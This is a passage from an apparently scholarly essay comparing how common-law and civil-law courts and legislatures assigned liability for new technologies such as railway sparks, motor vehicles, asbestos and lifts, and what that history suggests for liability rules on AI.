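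| Defective cars, United States | About 1910 | 1911 (1) | 1966 (56) | Some states, from 1973 (63) |
| Asbestos, several employers, England | 1930 | 2002 (72) | – | 2006 (76) |
| Asbestos, United States | 1934 | 1973 (39) | None for mass claims | None |
| *Civil law* | | | | |
| Railway sparks, German states outside Prussia | 1835 | 1853 (18) | 1886 (51) | 1940 (105) |
| Railway sparks, Prussia | 1838 | – | – | 1838 (0) |
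| Railway sparks, Italy | 1861 | 1860s (under 10) | 1915 (54), for railways | – |
| Motor vehicles, Germany | 1886 | – | – | 1909 (23) |
| Motor vehicles, France | About 1890 | 1930 (40) | 1930 (40) | 1985 (95) |
| Airship, Germany | 1908 | None | 1912 (4), for the owner | 1922 (14) |

Among cases that produced a helpful ruling, the median wait was 14 years in common-law courts and 18 in civil-law courts. The common-law waits range from one year to 72, so the legal family explains very little of the variation. Thirteen well-known cases are not a proper sample, and the asbestos figures partly reflect how slowly the disease develops. But the highest courts of France and England eased asbestos claims within three months of each other in 2002, on quite different legal grounds.

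The two traditions differ more in the speed of their legislatures than in the speed of their courts. In the common-law cases that got a general statute, the median wait was 72 years, compared with 23 years in the civil-law cases. But the three quick statutes were all Prussian or German, and France took 95 years to pass a law on road accidents. Germany also had the slowest statute in the table, on fire damage outside Prussia.

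The three rules that courts settled fastest, on airships, railway workers and, in England, motor vehicles, all went against the victims. A rule that denies victims a claim is easier to settle than one that gives them a new right, because courts need further cases to define the limits of a new right, and a denial discourages people from bringing more cases.

### Railway sparks in Italy

Fires started by railway sparks allow the fairest comparison, since similar engines burned similar crops in every country. Martín-Casals finds that Spanish courts, like English ones, required proof of the railway's fault from the outset. French courts made businesses pay for the effects if they troubled their neighbours much more than traditional businesses did, even if they had taken every precaution. In 1902 the appeal court at Toulouse reached the same result under article 1384, holding a railway liable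 even though its engine carried equipment to stop sparks.

Italian courts tried both approaches in turn. In the 1860s, when the new kingdom had some 2,500 kilometres of track, some courts treated escaping sparks as proof that the railway had taken poor precautions. Others presumed the railway was at fault unless it could prove *force majeure* or the victim's own negligence, and did not accept proof of care as a defence. This second approach is close to the rule the French Cour de cassation adopted for lorries in 1930.

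Italian judges also relied on property rights. In 1877 the Court of Appeal of Florence called property "sacred and inviolable" and held that a railway's licence did not include a right to set fire to neighbouring land. The compensation landowners had received when the line was built covered only current and permanent damage. English opponents of the 1905 bill took the opposite view of such payments. In May 1914 the Court of Cassation of Florence added that only a statute could limit ownership in this way. Courts in Naples and Bologna also found for landowners. In 1915 the case law reversed, and landowners had to prove fault.

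English judges had made a similar shift by 1893, so farmers in both Italy and England did best while the railways were new. German judges, however, reaffirmed the landowner's right to damages in 1904.

### Are like cases decided alike?

Law is coherent if courts decide like cases alike, both across courts and over time. The United States was the least consistent across courts. In 1915 and 1916, a federal court and a state court in New York disagreed about whether a carmaker was liable for a rotten wheel, and Mississippi's courts took another half-century to agree with New York's. But courts within a national system also disagreed. English courts reached opposite results on the same locomotive equipment in 1900 and 1901, and French appeal courts divided evenly over the 1982 ruling on careless pedestrians.

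German courts were the most consistent over time. In 1912 they refused to extend strict liability to a machine that no statute covered, and they still refuse such extensions. English judges relaxed the standard for railways over half a century, Italian judges reversed theirs, and the French Cour de cassation abandoned its 1982 rule within five years.

Which country's courts look more coherent also depends on which cases count as alike. German courts applied their rules more consistently, but French courts were more consistent in how they treated injured people. German law put a bystander struck by a train and one struck by an airship in different classes, though both had suffered much the same harm. French judges applied one rule to lorries, handcarts and soda siphons.

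### Does the common law adapt better?

Economists who study "legal origins" compare countries by the legal family they inherited or adopted. In *Law and Finance* (1998), La Porta and colleagues compared the rights of shareholders and creditors in 49 countries. Common-law countries generally protected investors best and countries with French-style codes worst, with German and Scandinavian law in between. Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine (2003) tested whether such differences arise because some legal traditions adapt better to new conditions or because some protect investors more against the state. They found more support for adaptability, which they measured partly by whether judges may base decisions on earlier cases. On their account, English and German law adapt more readily than French law.

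The cases on machine accidents do not fit this ranking. French judges derived strict liability for harm caused by almost any object from half a sentence in the Civil Code, while German judges waited for statutes. The legal-origins studies measured financial markets, so their findings could be correct for those markets but a poor guide to accidents.

According to a related theory, the common law improves by itself. Richard Posner, an American judge and economist of law, argued in 1973 that judges have reasons to prefer efficient rules. Others added that inefficient rules cause more losses, so people challenge them in court more often. In *The Evolution of Precedent*, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer modelled judges who have personal biases and for whom changing precedents takes effort. In their model, the law became efficient only in very special circumstances, but it improved on average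 under more plausible conditions.

Niblett, Posner and Shleifer (2010) later tested the theory on real cases in *The Evolution of a Legal Rule*. They collected 461 decisions by American state appeal courts between 1970 and 2005 on the "economic loss rule" in construction disputes. This rule bars tort claims for purely financial loss. If badly fitted windows let in rain, the owner cannot sue the builder in tort for the cost of refitting them, but can sue if the rain ruins the furniture.

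The researchers recorded whether each court applied the rule or made an exception. They separated exceptions that most states accept, such as fraud, from "idiosyncratic" ones that other courts reject. All exceptions should become rarer if the law were converging on a simple rule, but only the idiosyncratic ones should become rarer if it were converging on a rule with standard exceptions.

| Court's decision | Cases | Share |
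|---|---|---|
| Applied the rule | 290 | 63% |
| Made a generally recognised exception | 114 | 25% |
| Made an idiosyncratic exception | 57 | 12% |

Neither happened. Exceptions became rarer until the early 1990s and then more common again. Idiosyncratic exceptions fell to about a tenth of cases in the mid-1990s before rising. Niblett and colleagues say they would have concluded that the law had converged if they had done the study ten years earlier. Neighbouring states also disagreed about whether homeowners could sue careless builders for financial loss, which Colorado allowed and Utah did not. At least one judge dissented in 19 per cent of the cases with idiosyncratic exceptions, compared with 9 per cent of those with standard ones, so differences in the facts probably don't fully explain the disagreement.

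The study covers one contested rule, and 88 per cent of the decisions followed either the rule or a standard exception, which many lawyers would call good agreement. But construction hardly changed in those years, and courts have a harder task with a technology that changes every few months. Strict product liability did spread across most states in about fifteen years, but mainly because the American Law Institute had written a text that courts could adopt whole.

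### The case against new liability laws

Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that legislatures should usually leave new technology to the general law. In Dickinson's account, people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then demand a statute. But legislators cannot know how the technology will develop, large companies shape the rules to keep out competitors, and the rules are hard to update. Dickinson argues that ordinary tort law already gives judges the tools they need for AI.

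Dickinson lists several of these tools. Judges could require proof of fault and leave other losses to insurance, or impose strict liability for physical injuries. They could infer negligence from the accident itself. In 2013, for example, a federal judge let claims over sudden acceleration proceed against Toyota although the claimants' expert could not identify a precise software bug. Judges could also compare an AI system's record with the average harm that people and other AI systems cause at the same task.

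The lift is the main example of an ordinary machine. Elisha Otis demonstrated a safety brake in New York in 1854, and courts later judged lift accidents by the usual standard of reasonable care. Legislators then added special rules, some of them odd. Minnesota required licensed lift attendants only in cities of more than 50,000 people, and New York barred women from the job before seven in the morning. Other statutes that Dickinson cites in passing seem sensible, such as those requiring safety clutches and automatic doors.

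The lift cases are also less reassuring than Dickinson suggests. In 1895 Wisconsin's supreme court dismissed an injured person's claim against a lift manufacturer because the two had no contract. The general law did cover the claim, but through the privity rule, which courts later abandoned as unjust.

An early railway statute supports part of Dickinson's argument. Wilde describes an Act of 1836 for a short line into central London that required a wire hood on top of every engine's chimney, with gaps of no more than an eighth of an inch. Nobody built the line, but a national law of this kind might have locked in a poor design, since engineers later found that a mesh worked better inside an extended smokebox. Prussia's statute of 1838 specified who had to pay rather than which device to use, and it lasted 102 years. Dickinson's points about ignorance and outdated rules are much stronger objections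 to statutes that specify equipment than to statutes that assign liability.

Industry influence is a problem in both legislatures and courts. In 1905, railway directors sat in the House of Commons, and in court the railway companies hired better experts than the farmers could. In *A Common Law for the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Cuéllar (2019), then a justice of California's supreme court, makes a more modest claim than Dickinson's. He describes the common law as a "backstop" that already regulates AI, which leaves room for public agencies.

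Dean Ball objects to expanding liability, whether judges or legislators do it. In the newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball argues that American innovation has flourished where liability is limited, citing COVID vaccines, rocket launches, mobile phone masts and social media. Software makers have also been hard to sue, because their product is intangible, they have no agreed standard of care and customers sign away their rights. Ball expects courts to break down this protection for AI, and thinks developers should offer a compromise before that happens, such as accepting a regulator or agreed best practices in return for protection from suits.

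Ball would prefer to try a return to contract, in which AI systems acting for the developer and the customer would negotiate who bears which risks, and the developer would be immune from tort claims. A florist might get generous terms and a hospital stricter ones. Ball says this would probably not work for catastrophes.

Congress protected some industries from liability because they seemed valuable, so the list of protected industries does not establish that liability would have stopped them. Small aircraft are better evidence for Ball, since two manufacturers resumed production soon after Congress limited their liability. The contract proposal has a worse record, since in 1960 the major American carmakers all used the same clause and buyers had nothing to negotiate. A reader commenting on Ball's essay also noted that a bystander has no contract with the developer. Ball would have contracts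 provide for bystanders, but bystanders would have no say in the terms.

### How tort law absorbs inventions

*Of Frightened Horses and Autonomous Vehicles* (Graham, 2012) draws five themes from the first cases on cars, aircraft, broadcasting and Tasers. Most of these themes fit the older machines well.

The first cases about an invention may be atypical, but the rules they produce persist. The defence that protected English railways from fire claims came from a prosecution over frightened horses, and the rule that defeated injured engine drivers' claims came from a case about a butcher's van. Judges also rely on analogies of form that become outdated, as when Buick invoked law from the age of the stagecoach. They find it hard to separate a machine's unreasonable risks from its benefits, as they did with the airship. Early users have more trouble recovering damages than later ones, as the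 first American motorists did.

Graham also expects few claims for a long time, because victims and their lawyers do not know whether they can win. Victims of steam boilers did seem to sue rarely, but claims over chatbots have come quickly. Sewell Setzer's mother sued eight months after his death, and dozens of suits followed within two years. Specialist lawyers now look for new kinds of claim.

Gifford offers a more ambitious model, in which four factors determine whether American tort law responds to a new technology with negligence, strict liability or automatic compensation with limited damages. The factors are how often the technology injures people, how badly, how hard fault is to prove and how useful the technology seems. Factory machines, for instance, were useful and dangerous, and their victims struggled to prove fault, so legislatures chose limited automatic compensation. Gifford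 expects a similar system for driverless cars.

The model explains the timing of American changes fairly well, but cars fit it less well. The death rate from car accidents rose fivefold between 1913 and 1931, and cars caused 29 per cent of all accidental deaths in 1929. Yet for decades no state responded by adopting automatic compensation. Some eventually did, and Gifford points out that insurers in the other states came to settle routine claims by formula, regardless of the formal law.

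The comparison between countries is a stronger objection to Gifford's account. Locomotives were equally useful and threw much the same sparks in Prussia and England, yet the two countries chose opposite rules. Gifford set out to explain only American law, but if the technology determined the rule, it should have had similar effects elsewhere. The four factors seem to explain why a rule comes under pressure better than they explain what replaces it.

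### What legislators do after the courts

Once courts have acted, or seem about to, legislators have four main options.

| Response | Example | Effect on victims |
|---|---|---|
| Codify | British Compensation Act, 2006 | Restored full damages for mesothelioma |
| Replace | Workers' compensation | Certain but limited payment instead of a lawsuit |
| Cap | British Railway Fires Act, 1905 | No need to prove fault, but at most £100 |
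| Grant immunity | American gun makers' act, 2005 | Most claims barred |

Replacing lawsuits can save a great deal of money. Gifford cites estimates that administration takes 15 to 20 per cent of the cost of workers' compensation claims, compared with 50 to 55 per cent for tort claims.

A cap on damages can cancel much of the right to claim them. Section 1 of the *Railway Fires Act 1905* gave farmers a change they had wanted for decades by removing the defence of statutory authority for crop fires, but inflation then eroded the sum they could claim. Parliament did not raise the limit to £3,000 until 1981, thirteen years after the last scheduled steam trains. It also let the minister raise the limit by order, but no minister had used this power when City, University of London's *Railway sparks and line side fires* appeared in 2019. Maryland handled this better, because its cap on damages for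 pain and suffering, set at $500,000 in 1994, rises by $15,000 every year.

Immunity is the most drastic response. From 1998 more than thirty American cities and counties sued gun makers over the cost of shootings, often for public nuisance. Courts dismissed many of the suits but let some go ahead. In 2005 Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which bars most claims against makers and dealers over crimes committed with their guns. The Act also ordered courts to dismiss pending suits of that kind. A victim can still sue over a defective gun, or if the company knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns. Families of children murdered at Sandy Hook school sued under the marketing exception and settled for $73 million in 2022. In 2025 the US Supreme Court held that the Act barred Mexico's suit against American gun makers.

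Legislators moved fastest when a ruling hurt an organised group. Congress passed Section 230 within a year of a New York decision that held an online service liable for a user's post. Parliament reversed a House of Lords ruling on mesothelioma in under twelve weeks, under pressure from trade unions. English farmers organised late and waited 73 years for a statute.

### Juries, fees, insurance and welfare

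Some differences between countries have little to do with codes or precedents. American juries still decide many tort trials, England largely gave up civil juries in the twentieth century, and French and German judges decide such cases without juries. A jury gives no reasons, so it can be impossible to tell whether two opposite verdicts reflect different facts or different standards.

American lawyers often take a share of the winnings instead of a fee, and a claimant who loses does not usually pay the other side's lawyers. In England and Germany the loser generally does. When a mill owner conceded Elizabeth Cottrell's claim in 1840, the legal costs were six times the damages. A farmer who sued over one burnt haystack could lose far more than the haystack was worth, so fewer cases were brought and judges had fewer chances to correct a bad rule.

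Insurance can matter more than the liability rule. Britain made drivers insure in 1930 but never made them strictly liable. France made them strictly liable in the same year but did not require insurance until 1958. Between those dates, a French pedestrian had a stronger claim than a British one but might find that the driver could not pay.

Public welfare reduces the need to sue. Gladys Escola, a waitress injured by an exploding bottle, sued after workers' compensation fell short. A British waitress with the same injury after 1948 would have had free treatment from the National Health Service. European courts may have made fewer rules about some products because fewer injured people needed to sue.
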